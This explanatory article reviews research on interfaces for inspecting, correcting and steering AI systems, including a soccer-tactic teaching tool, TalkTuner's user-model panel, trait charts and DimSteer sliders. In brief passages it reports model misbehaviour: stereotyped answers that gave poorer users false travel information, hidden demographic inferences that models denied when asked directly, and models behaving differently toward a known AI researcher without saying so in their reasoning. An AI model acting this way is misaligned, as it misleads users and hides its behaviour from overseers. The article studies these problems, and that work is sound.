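The user stands on a lawn wearing a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual teammates and opponents. They walk to move, use a controller to pass and shoot, and talk through their decisions. In one activity, the user tries to lure an opponent away from the goal. They move to the side of the field to receive a pass, then shoot if there is a clear line and otherwise pass back.

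The software matches the user's words to a log of events, so that "shoot" appears next to the moment when the user shot. It gives this transcript and the video to a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, together with a library of functions written for soccer. Some functions are actions, such as moving or passing. Others check conditions, such as who has the ball or whether a passing lane is open. The model combines them into a program. For the luring tactic, it wrote roughly this:

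1. Move to either side of the field.
2. Wait until you have the ball.
3. Wait until the lane to your teammate or the lane to the goal is clear.
4. If the lane to your teammate is clear, pass back. Otherwise, if the lane to the goal is clear, shoot.

The program is more general than a recording of the user's two demonstrations. The model turns the demonstrations into ranges, such as a typical minimum and maximum distance from another player, and the program picks positions within those ranges each time it runs.

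With the steps in plain words, two possible problems are easy to see. The first is that the user wanted to shoot if possible and pass back only if not, but the program checks for the pass first. With both lanes open, the player would pass, unless the condition behind "lane to your teammate is clear" also requires the shot to be blocked. The second is that the player will wait forever if neither lane ever opens.

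### Playing it back and correcting it

The system shows users a flow chart of the program's steps and the conditions that connect them, and users can click to see descriptions. An avatar then acts out the program in several variations of the scene. It pauses before each action while a synthetic voice gives the reason, such as "Lane to goal is clear, take the shot."

Users correct either display by pointing and talking. Someone watching the luring tactic could pause the avatar, click on a spot near the edge of the field, and explain that the player should move further out, around the mark, to draw the opponent away. The model receives the old program and this feedback, with instructions to change only the relevant part. Here it should change the area in step 1 but not the passing or shooting, so that the avatar runs wider every time.

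Step 1 also caused a misunderstanding. One user moved to the side while staying near the teammate with the ball, and said to "move around here". The model learned only to move to the side, so it allowed positions near the goal and far from the teammate.

The avatar's movements accurately show what the program does, because the program produces them. The model writes the spoken reasons alongside the code, so they may not match the conditions the program checks. For example, the avatar may mention a clear lane when the program checks something else. Corrections are also less exact than in EluciDebug, because a language model has to interpret the user's words and rewrite the code.

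### What happened with 20 players

Twenty experienced soccer players each taught the system one of three tactics in an hour-long session. After two demonstrations, they could correct the flow chart once and the avatar's performance once. Sixteen people made one correction, three made two, and one made none.

Of the 20 participants, 19 found teaching easy and 18 found correcting easy. All 20 found the avatar's narrated performance easy to follow, compared with 16 for the flow chart. Five said the flow charts became hard to interpret as they grew.

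Participants scored the programs themselves. For correctness, they watched three performances and rated them against a checklist they had seen before teaching. For completeness, they drew the flow chart they had intended, and the score was the share of its steps and connections that also appeared in the system's chart.

The first programs averaged 70% for correctness and 77% for completeness. Corrections raised completeness by an average of 16.68 percentage points (p = 0.03). Correctness rose by 6.87 points, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.10). People's agreement that the result was accurate enough to teach someone else also rose, from 3.5 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

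The completeness gain is an average over only 12 people, because the researchers left out programs that scored 100% both before and after correction. Counting the other eight people as unchanged would reduce the gain to about 10 points. The researchers give the standard deviation as 18.52 in their discussion, but that is the median in their detailed results, where the standard deviation is 36.54. They probably used the wrong number in the discussion. With that average and median, a standard deviation of 36.54 is possible only if some programs became less complete after correction.

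The measure penalised missing steps but not unnecessary ones, so a chart full of redundant branches could score 100%. Participants drew their intended charts after seeing both of the system's versions, which may have made their drawings more like the corrected version.

Seven people's programs did not improve on either measure, some for more than one reason. In four cases, the avatar got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the display didn't show which condition it was. Two people wanted to change the curve of a run, but the function library couldn't express that. In two cases, the correction damaged the program. To save time, the software left out the original videos when it sent the model feedback on the avatar's performance, and the model deleted branches that the participants wanted to keep. One participant had ended with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model treated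 this as an instruction and cut the program short.

The study can't show how many errors people missed. Participants were the only judges, so an error they overlooked didn't lower the score. Three performances also may not have reached every branch of a program.

### What a comparison would add

Every participant used the whole system, with no comparison condition, so the gains could have come from reading the flow chart, watching the avatar, or giving the model more information. A third demonstration might have worked just as well. Of the ten people whose first programs scored above 80% on either measure, nine had explained the purpose of their actions and seven had described what to do if things went differently. Asking everyone for both at the start might have made some corrections unnecessary. The study also didn't test whether people could tell when to rely on the avatar.

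Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, compared several versions of a related tool. Sixty people programmed a simulated robot to do tasks such as setting a table. The program is a behaviour tree, a diagram of actions and checks that users can rearrange by dragging. An AI assistant suggests improved trees, and users can lock any part it must not change. People did better with the full tool than without the assistant, and better than the assistant did alone, so their involvement improved the result. The soccer study could not test whether user involvement had this effect.

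The tool also has a display that might have helped the players whose avatars got stuck. During a simulation, parts of the tree have a green border if they succeeded, a red one if they failed and a yellow one if they are still running. Parts that the program didn't reach are grey.

### Correcting a single food record

In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied corrections that apply only to the current case. Their app estimates a meal's foods, portions and nutrients from a photograph. A photograph often can't show what kind of milk is in a glass, so the person who drank it may need to correct the record.

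In the example, the app has recorded 183 g of whole milk. The user corrects this to unsweetened almond milk by typing it or picking it from a list of suggestions. The app estimates the record again only after the user submits the correction. The food and its nutrients change, but the weight stays at 183 g. The user can compare the new record with the original before accepting it.

This comparison matters because changing the food can also change the portion size, weight and nutrient fields, so the new estimate may alter a value that was already right. The underlying model does not learn from the correction, so it may label the next glass of almond milk as whole milk again.

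In a within-subjects study, 30 people each corrected five records by describing the change and five by searching a food database and editing the fields in MyFitnessPal, a commercial diet app. All the differences in the table were statistically significant.

| | Describing the change | Searching and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, 0 to 100 (median) | 35.8 | 55.0 |
| Time for five records (mean) | 251 seconds | 318 seconds |
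| Clicks for five records (mean) | 21 | 44 |
| Trust, 1 to 5 (median) | 4 | 3 |
| Error in energy (mean) | 72 kcal | 103 kcal |

Twenty-seven people preferred describing the change. Errors in protein, carbohydrate and fat did not differ significantly between the two methods.

Everyone used MyFitnessPal first, so practice may explain some of the time saved. The two apps also used different systems to estimate nutrients, which could account for the lower energy error however people made corrections. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

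Participants also had a card telling them what the food was and how it had been prepared, so they only had to judge the portion. The study is therefore good evidence about the effort of making a correction that someone already has in mind. It provides little evidence about whether people would notice the mistake themselves, or spot a new one in the revised record. Their higher trust may have been justified, but the study didn't test whether they trusted accurate records more than inaccurate ones.

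### Corrections that last

All the effects of a correction to a food record can fit on one screen. The display needs to make the changes easy to find, including those in fields the user didn't mention, and Liu and colleagues suggest highlighting them. A plan that an AI agent writes for a single task is similar. A correction to the soccer program, however, also affects situations the user hasn't seen, so the display needs to show when the new instruction will apply.

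It is often unclear how widely a correction should apply. Remembering the almond milk would let the food app save the user from correcting breakfast every day, but the app might then get a latte in a café wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of someone telling a robot not to spill coffee on their laptop. A language model adds the laptop to the features the robot considers, widens that feature to cover all electronics, and removes a feature that no longer matters. In simulations, a method that could only add features scored a perfect 1 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing one was too narrow. Applying a correction too widely is also risky. *Decision Context* (2026) warns that a rule used in the wrong case can leave an agent worse off than having no memory.

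One way to manage this risk is to show people what a lasting correction will affect before they accept it. *Semantic Commit* (2025) describes an interface that does this for AI tools' stored instructions by finding those that conflict with a new one. Half the study's participants chose to flag the conflicts first and then resolve them individually, though they could have had the AI revise everything together.

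A system can store a correction and still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 29 checks of preferences that users had expressed in earlier corrections, such as cleaning up temporary files. The agents passed 32% of the checks with no reminder, 55% when given all the rules in writing, and 70% when the rules specified where they applied and software checked the agents' work against them. In a program like the soccer one, by contrast, a corrected step runs whenever the program reaches it, although the correction itself may be wrong.

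Users may also need access to the stored representation. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents saved users' claims in their notes and later relied on them. With one agent, taking a claim back in conversation reduced later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while explicitly editing the notes reduced them to 30.3%.

Lasting corrections can be worth this extra work. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) turned corrections to 299 answers about clinical trials into 24 small programs that calculate values from the data. On 1,201 new questions, the accuracy of those values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. Experts still have to approve the programs, but checking 24 programs is far less work than checking every answer. The corrections came from reference answers rather than from people, so the test doesn't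 show how well the method would handle a mistaken correction. A program built from one would repeat the mistake on every question it was used for.

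## TalkTuner, a display of a chatbot's internal model of its user

TalkTuner is a chatbot with a panel beside the conversation that shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can change an estimate, and the chatbot then answers as it would for someone of that description. Software reads the estimates from the language model's activations as the conversation goes on, whereas some AI agents keep written notes about their users that people can open and edit.

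*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, which is built on Llama-2-Chat-13B. Meta released this model openly in 2023, so researchers could read and change its activations. The paper calls a chatbot's internal estimate of who it is talking to its "user model". Two of the researchers, Viégas and Wattenberg, give an everyday hint that chatbots have a user model in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (2024). In a Portuguese conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, and then switched to feminine ones.

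### Reading the estimate

The panel relies on probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict something, such as a user's age group, from a network's activations. Training a probe for age requires conversations with users whose age is known, and real chat logs rarely record age. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users with a given attribute, generating between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. The conversations covered four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status.

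To read the user's age, the software adds an unfinished sentence after the conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and records the activations at its last word. The user doesn't see this sentence. The activations at one layer form a list *h* of 5,120 numbers. For each category, the probe has learned a list *θ* of the same length. As with Lu and colleagues' assistant direction, the total *θ·h* measures the trait, and the formula from the sparrow example turns it into a probability:

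*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*θ·h*)).

If there were only two activations, *h* = (1, 2), and the list of weights for low socioeconomic status were *θ* = (0.6, −0.8), the total would be 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 and the probability 27%. Researchers call such a probe linear because it only weights the activations and adds them. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might infer the user's status itself from activations that merely recorded the words.

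The probes were right at least 94% of the time on role-played conversations not used in training. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that this figure is weak evidence of a user model. He trained a classifier on the same conversations without a language model, using only counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters.

| | Reading probes | Control probes | Word and letter counts |
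|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% |

TalkTuner uses the control probes for steering. The counts did about as well as the reading probes because the role-players' messages made it obvious what kind of user they were playing. Some of the clues had nothing to do with the user. When Garg trained the counting classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style. Garg adds that the chatbot may still have a user model, because the test conversations were too easy to classify to show whether it does.

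Viégas and Wattenberg describe a harder test, in which they gave the chatbot sentences such as "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", with brands from Kia upwards, and compared the estimates of the user's status. They concluded that the probe responds to what users reveal about themselves and not only to the words they use. A classifier that adds up word counts would give "Rolls-Royce" the same weight in both sentences. The test is useful, but it is small and covers only one attribute.

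### Changing the estimate

To steer the chatbot towards a category, the software adds *N* × *θ* to the activations at several layers while the chatbot writes its answer. In the example above, with *N* = 3, the activations become (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.8, −0.4). The total rises from −1 to 2, and the probability of low status rises from 27% to 88%.

The probe's reading is bound to rise, because

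*θ·*(*h* + *Nθ*) = *θ·h* + *N*(*θ·θ*),

and *θ·θ* is always positive. A higher reading therefore proves nothing about the chatbot's behaviour. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers instead. They had the chatbot answer the same question under opposite settings, such as male and female, and asked GPT-4 which answer belonged to which setting. Guessing would be right half the time. When they steered with the lists from the reading probes, the success rate was 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the attribute.

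A second set of probes, the control probes, did better, at 0.93 to 1.00. They learned from the activations at the end of the user's message, with no added sentence. They give better control even though they are two or three percentage points worse at identifying the user, as the table shows. This is probably because the added sentence sets the network a different task. After "I think the age of this user is", the network is about to name an age, whereas after the user's message it is about to produce the answer that steering has to change.

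TalkTuner therefore uses one set of lists to read the chatbot's internal model of the user and another to change it. Dragging a bar in EluciDebug changed the number that the bar displayed, whereas TalkTuner's estimate and its control are separate approximations of the internal model, and neither is exact.

Steering is better evidence of a user model than accuracy on role-plays, because the answers change while the conversation's wording stays the same. But a direction that made words like "budget" more likely would also have passed GPT-4's evaluation, even if it represented nothing about the user.

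### A trip to the Maldives

Each of the four attributes in the panel has its own categories, and the estimates change as the user types. According to a story from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult.

Users can also pin a category, which holds it fixed and steers later answers. In one conversation, the chatbot planned a ten-day trip to the Maldives, then an eight-day trip once socioeconomic status was pinned to low. A person who saw only the eight-day plan couldn't know that an assumption about their income had shortened it, though someone short of money might welcome the cheaper holiday. The panel lets users see the assumption, change it, and compare the two plans.

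A second example from Viégas and Wattenberg is harder to defend as helpful tailoring. A user in Boston asks how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot mentions direct and connecting flights when the user's status is set to middle, but says there are no direct flights when it is set to low. Both answers can't be true, so one kind of user gets a false answer.

### What 19 people made of it

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people, most of them highly educated, to try the chatbot alone, with a panel they could only read, and with a panel they could also change. The EluciDebug experiment had no read-only version. With so few participants, the study is more useful for learning what people noticed than for measuring differences between the versions.

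After six turns of conversation, the user model was right 78% of the time. Over all turns, including early ones with little evidence, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The gap could be chance in a group this small. It could also arise if the model defaults to "male" until there is evidence that the user is a woman, which would make its early guesses right for men. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar default in three later models, whose average user came out as male, European and middle-income, though with limited confidence.

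In the questionnaire, participants valued being able to see the user model and felt more in control of the chatbot. Many were surprised that the chatbot had one. Their trust rose when the estimates matched who they were, and fell when they changed a setting and found that the answers followed stereotypes. In Viégas and Wattenberg's summary, people became "wiser and more distrustful".

Only the fall in trust has much to support it, so the overall result is hard to call calibration. A chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give them bad holiday advice, so a correct estimate is little reason to trust what it recommends. Users do have good reason to distrust a chatbot whose answers get worse when the user is presented as poorer. The pins may have exaggerated this problem, though, because the researchers chose how strongly to steer, and strong steering could produce more stereotyped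 answers than a real user from that group would get. The study also didn't measure whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, or whether their changes led to better answers.

Five participants felt some discomfort. One disliked the thought of an AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen", and another worried that the chatbot would come to know far more than the four attributes and that nobody would notice without a panel. But a third assumed that the user model would exist anyway and said "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

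A later study of people's own chat histories suggests that curiosity is the more common reaction. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that software had drawn from their past conversations. Participants were more interested than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. Some wanted to correct wrong inferences. Others accepted correct ones but wanted to limit who could use them, and a pin can't do that. The software worked from exported text, so it showed what a system could infer about someone, not what ChatGPT had assumed when it answered them.

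### Wrong about the user, right about the chatbot

People who use TalkTuner can compare its estimates with the facts about themselves, and the 78% figure is based on the same comparison. This comparison doesn't test whether the display is faithful to how the chatbot treats the user. Suppose a woman asks about repairing her car and the chatbot answers as it would answer a man. If the panel shows "male", it is wrong about her but faithful, and she learns something useful about the chatbot's answers. If it shows "female", it is right about her but unfaithful, and she sees no reason to change it.

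Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, measured the two separately. They took real conversations, added a request, such as one for a realistic obituary of the user, and recorded which gender Llama 3.1 8B assumed in its answer, which they call the model's revealed belief. They then trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its answers matched the user's true gender 61% of the time and the revealed belief 73% of the time. If both figures cover the same conversations, then in at least 12% of them the decoder correctly identified the gender the chatbot would assume, even though the user's true gender was different.

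The method was hard to extend beyond gender because many of the added requests had biases of their own. For example, when Choi and colleagues asked the Llama 3.1 models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female.

Asking the chatbot what it has assumed doesn't work well either. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, repeated Chen and colleagues' probing and steering on three newer models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. They wrote conversations from templates to control what the user revealed. When users who had said nothing about their race mentioned things stereotypically linked to Asian people, such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, up from 7.4% without the stereotypes. Yet when users asked directly about their demographics, no model named the stereotyped group in more than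 2% of its answers. Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Some of these assumptions persisted even when users had stated who they were. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where a user's hobbies clashed with the gender they had given at the start. Steering the model towards the stated group made that group the model's most likely one in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups.

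Neplenbroek and colleagues mostly could not stop models from inferring users' demographics. They had trained their probes with an extra category for "no information", but steering towards it generally led the models to mention the stereotyped group *more* often in answers to indirect questions. This is a problem for a panel like TalkTuner's, since a user may well want advice that assumes nothing about their race or income. Yan, Wu and Le take a different approach in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). They measure how far demographic cues shift a model's activations, and use the average direction of that shift to suppress it.

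### One representation for reading and writing

Probes trained on role-plays and templates may also work poorly on ordinary conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit cue about the user. For Llama 3.1 8B, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.43 at recovering what the model had inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on that task. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained their probes on explicit introductions, so their exact percentages should be read with some caution. TalkTuner's probes may have the same weakness, since its role-players were supposed to make their attributes apparent.

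Holmov and colleagues' method replaces TalkTuner's two sets of probes with one representation, trained for both reading and writing. It uses two copies of the same chatbot. The first processes a conversation, and a learned table of numbers, *A*, compresses its activations *h* into a much shorter list, *v* = *Ah*, with 128 entries. A second learned table, *B*, expands *v* into a full-length list, *Bv*, which the software adds to the second copy's activations. The second copy is not given the conversation, so all its information about the user comes through *v*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, until the second copy answers multiple-choice questions about the user as the first would.

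On Llama 3.1 8B, steering through this representation changed 78% of the answers about the user to the chosen value. Steering the ordinary activations by the same amount changed 21%, and random steering changed 13%. The advantage was smaller on two other models. But steering one attribute also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes. If a user corrected their income on a dashboard, the chatbot might also change its estimate of their education or politics, and a display of only the corrected attribute would not show this.

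The training target is rightly the model's own answers about its user, not the user's true attributes, because the display is meant to be faithful to the model. But multiple-choice questions are a fairly direct way of asking, and Neplenbroek and colleagues' results show that models can answer direct questions one way and treat the user another. *Revealed* beliefs would be a stricter target, if researchers could find enough requests that don't bias the answer. Other work, such as *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), applies steering to tastes instead of demographics, letting people set preferences such as cost with a slider or have the chatbot infer them.

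Llama 2 is now several generations old, but current models still adapt to whoever they seem to be talking to. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented the user to 24 models as Amanda Askell, who leads the character training of Anthropic's Claude models. When predicting their own behaviour, 22 of the models were less confident with her than with ordinary users. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 3% of their reasoning traces, so reading those traces would rarely have revealed the change.

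Activations may reveal more. Anthropic's interpretability research publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a method that turns the activations of models up to Claude Opus 4.6 into written descriptions, some of which include the user's gender. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so the descriptions need the same checks as a probe. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, so its users will get a panel like TalkTuner's only if the company that runs the model builds one.

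## Displays and sliders for traits inside a language model

TalkTuner's panel shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user. Similar methods can estimate traits of the chatbot itself, such as how empathetic or sycophantic (prone to flattery and agreement) it will be. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a display of these traits for people who design their own chatbots. Users write a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and see a chart of the personality those instructions are likely to produce. The chart is meant to warn them about side effects. For example, an instruction to "be supportive" might produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea.

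The chart only shows traits. DimSteer, a writing tool from 2026, has sliders that change them.

### From contrasting responses to a score

The chatbots in *Neural Transparency* run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For each trait, a second language model wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts. One pair for empathy contrasts an instruction to show compassion and genuine care with an instruction to stick to facts and dismiss the person's feelings. Llama then answered 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job, under each of the ten prompts. A third model rated how strongly each of the 400 answers expressed the trait, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't match their prompt.

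They then made a trait vector by subtracting the average activations for the unempathetic answers from the average for the empathetic ones. Lu and colleagues had used the same method to find the assistant direction.

To score a new system prompt, the software takes the activations *a* at the prompt's last token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) and measures how far they point along the trait vector *b*:

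*s* = (*a·b*)/‖*b*‖.

Here ‖*b*‖ is the length of *b*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the network had only two activations, with averages of (4, 5) for empathetic answers and (1, 1) for unempathetic ones. Then *b* = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, on the empathetic side, and one with activations (2, −4) scores (6 − 16)/5 = −2, on the unempathetic side. Dividing by ‖*b*‖ keeps the length of *b* from affecting the score, so doubling *b* to (6, 8) would still give the first prompt (12 + 8)/10 = 2.

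The range of scores still differed by trait, so the researchers divided each score by the most extreme one from prompts written to express that trait as strongly as possible. If the highest empathy score were 5, the first prompt's score of 2 would appear as 40% empathetic. The percentage only compares the prompt's activations with those of an extreme prompt, but it is easy to misread as the share of replies that will be empathetic.

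The chart arranges 16 traits, in eight opposite pairs, as wedges around a ring. A longer wedge means a higher score, and colours show whether a trait is desirable, undesirable or neutral.

To check the scores, the researchers had a language model write 25 more prompts for each trait, asking for levels from 1 to 5. They calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores explained by the requested level. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination (making things up). Two of the three traits included for safety reasons were among the three least well measured.

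Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Karny and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the network layer with the highest average R². A larger problem is that the trait level requested in the prompt may not match the chatbot's behaviour. A prompt for a very toxic assistant will probably contain words that make the request obvious, and the score could reflect those words without predicting the replies, much as word counts could identify the users in TalkTuner's role-played conversations. People can already read their own prompts, so the display is most useful for effects not stated in the prompt, which this test didn't cover.

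Shorter prompts also scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning, so a user could shrink a wedge just by adding a sentence.

### Higher trust, similar chatbots

In a between-subjects study, 80 people designed a chatbot to give emotional support in difficult times. One group of 42 saw the chart before chatting, while the other 38 people saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could go back to revise their system prompt.

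| | Definitions only | Chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |
| Prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |
| Got the character they wanted (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |

Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but their evidence is weak. Trust after the chat was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance. The group with the chart had also given somewhat higher trust ratings before seeing it (p = .193), so some of the final gap may have been there from the start. The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437).

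The two groups' final prompts had similar scores on every trait, so if the chart did raise trust, it wasn't because people had used it to make better chatbots. People who saw the chart were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, but they rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again 6.05.

The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot produce something acceptable. People also wrote fewer than two prompts on average, so the chart had few chances to influence their designs. One participant's experience shows how the chart might help. They had asked for truth and honesty, the chart showed that the chatbot wasn't prioritising these, and the chatbot then gave them false information.

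The paper's main argument for such displays is that people are "miscalibrated" about the chatbots they design. Before seeing any scores, participants guessed where their chatbot would fall between each pair of opposite traits. Their guesses differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. For example, they expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

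This comparison treats the scores as the truth, although nobody rated how the chatbots behaved. If someone expected an honest chatbot and got one, but the chart showed low honesty, the study would count them as wrong. Some of the disagreement may also come from the units. A score of 100% means the prompt matches one written to be as extreme as possible, so an ordinary prompt for a kind chatbot might get 50% while its author reasonably rates it 8 out of 10.

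People's guesses about which prompts would produce more of a trait correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. The 11 mismatches were not independent, because people placed both traits in a pair on the same scale. Anyone who guessed too high for "funny" was likely to guess too low for "serious".

### Turning thirty drafts into sliders

To change a trait in the chart, people had to rewrite their prompt and check the scores again. One participant found small adjustments difficult because a new prompt changed the chatbot's character more than expected. Sliders are meant for small adjustments, and *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses them to change the style of a draft. DimSteer looks for new traits each time someone asks it to write something, whereas the personality chart uses traits its designers chose in advance.

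Suppose a user wants an urgent message asking teammates to help fix a software crash. DimSteer has a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, write 30 drafts, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. DimSteer then averages the model's activations at one layer over the whole text of each draft, so each draft becomes one point.

A standard method called principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the 30 points are most spread out. Next it finds the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and then a third in the same way. With only two activations and four drafts, at (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 5), the first direction would run along the diagonal and no variation would be left for a second.

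These axes have no names, so another language model reads drafts from both ends of each axis, suggests a label of one or two words, and decides which end has more of that quality. The software removes near-duplicate labels, leaving one to three sliders. The sliders for the crash message were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness", and those for a description of a thunderstorm were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance".

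When the user moves a slider, the model writes a new version while the software steers its activations. If *h* is the list of activations, *v*ₖ is axis *k* scaled to a length of 1, and *α*ₖ is the slider's setting, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖(*α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + *α*₃*v*₃).

The factor ‖*h*‖ makes the size of the change proportional to the length of the activations. For example, *h* = (3, 4) has length 5, so setting a single slider with axis (1, 0) to 0.4 adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the first number and gives (5, 4). The settings run from −1.5 to 1.5, so a slider at either end adds a change 1.5 times as long as the original activations.

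Mallavarapu and Gu treat each slider as a guess about what the user might want. The interface shows sample text from both ends of each slider, highlights what has changed since the original draft, and lets users reset the sliders. Users can also add a slider by typing a name for it, and the software builds it from contrasting responses, much as Karny and colleagues built their trait vectors.

In an earlier test of the method, eight people made 245 requests for style changes across 20 writing prompts. About 73% of the top two axes matched something people had asked for, but on average the axes covered only 44% of what people wanted. In 76% of ratings, people judged that drafts from the two ends of an axis matched its label.

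### Less effort, but mixed preferences

Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 people revise the same five drafts both with DimSteer's sliders and by typing instructions to the same model. Half of them used the sliders first. DimSteer normally also accepts typed instructions, but participants had to rely on the sliders during the slider tasks.

| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, 1 to 7 (median) | 4.8 | 1.9 |
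| Time per task (mean) | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Perceived success, 1 to 7 (median) | 6 | 6 |
| People who felt more in control | 7 | 9 |
| People who preferred it overall | 5 | 11 |
| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

All 16 people reported a lower workload with the sliders than with instructions (p < .001) and finished faster, even though generating a draft for each new slider position took about 15 seconds. People could end the tasks whenever they were satisfied, yet the times varied surprisingly little, from 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders and from 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with instructions. Perceived success (p = .513), overall preference (p = .21) and sense of control (p = .804) did not differ reliably between the two.

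Only the participants judged whether the drafts had improved. They may have reached equally good results with less work, or settled for the changes the sliders offered. Some who preferred typing said it let them explain exactly what they wanted, and others asked for a mix of typing and sliders.

The sliders also gave people ideas for changes. All 16 people agreed that the sliders offered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One person wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the words until they saw "Dissonance". Another had already asked for "more seriousness" and only gained a better word for it when they saw "Formality".

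A list of suggestions made without looking inside the model might have helped just as much. In a follow-up, eight other people judged 81% of DimSteer's labels useful, compared with 84% of labels written by a commercial chatbot. They more often found DimSteer's labels both useful and unexpected (29% versus 17%), but they never used the sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that the main study can't separate the benefit of discovering axes in the activations from the benefit of having sliders at all.

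Participants generally agreed that the labels described what the sliders did (median rating 5 out of 7). They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described. Those ratings ranged from 3 to 7, and their median of 4.5 was not significantly above the neutral midpoint of 4 (p = .074).

Such side effects are likely because principal component analysis picks out whatever varies together. If the more formal drafts are also longer, one axis will cover both formality and length, but its short label may include only formality. Thirteen people used the change highlighting with the sliders. The researchers interpret this as people checking what the sliders did, but 11 also used it with typed instructions, so many may simply have found it useful for editing.

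When a slider's label is misleading, the user can see the new draft and reject it. A misleading wedge in the personality chart may go unnoticed unless the chatbot's behavior contradicts it. The slider has this advantage mainly for traits that one draft can reveal, such as formality. A tendency to flatter people may only become clear over many conversations. Unlike the TalkTuner study, neither study compared a read-only version with a steerable one, so differences between their results could come from the tasks as much as from the controls.

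### Why a label can fail to predict an effect

A label may correctly describe when a direction is active but not what happens when someone changes it. Much of the evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then check the name by steering the model with that feature at one typical strength.

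In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested a range of steering strengths. One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B was most active in answers that began by denying any personal thoughts or emotions, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the feature simply controlled disclaimers, turning it up should never reduce them. The researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and counted the answers with disclaimers.

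| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
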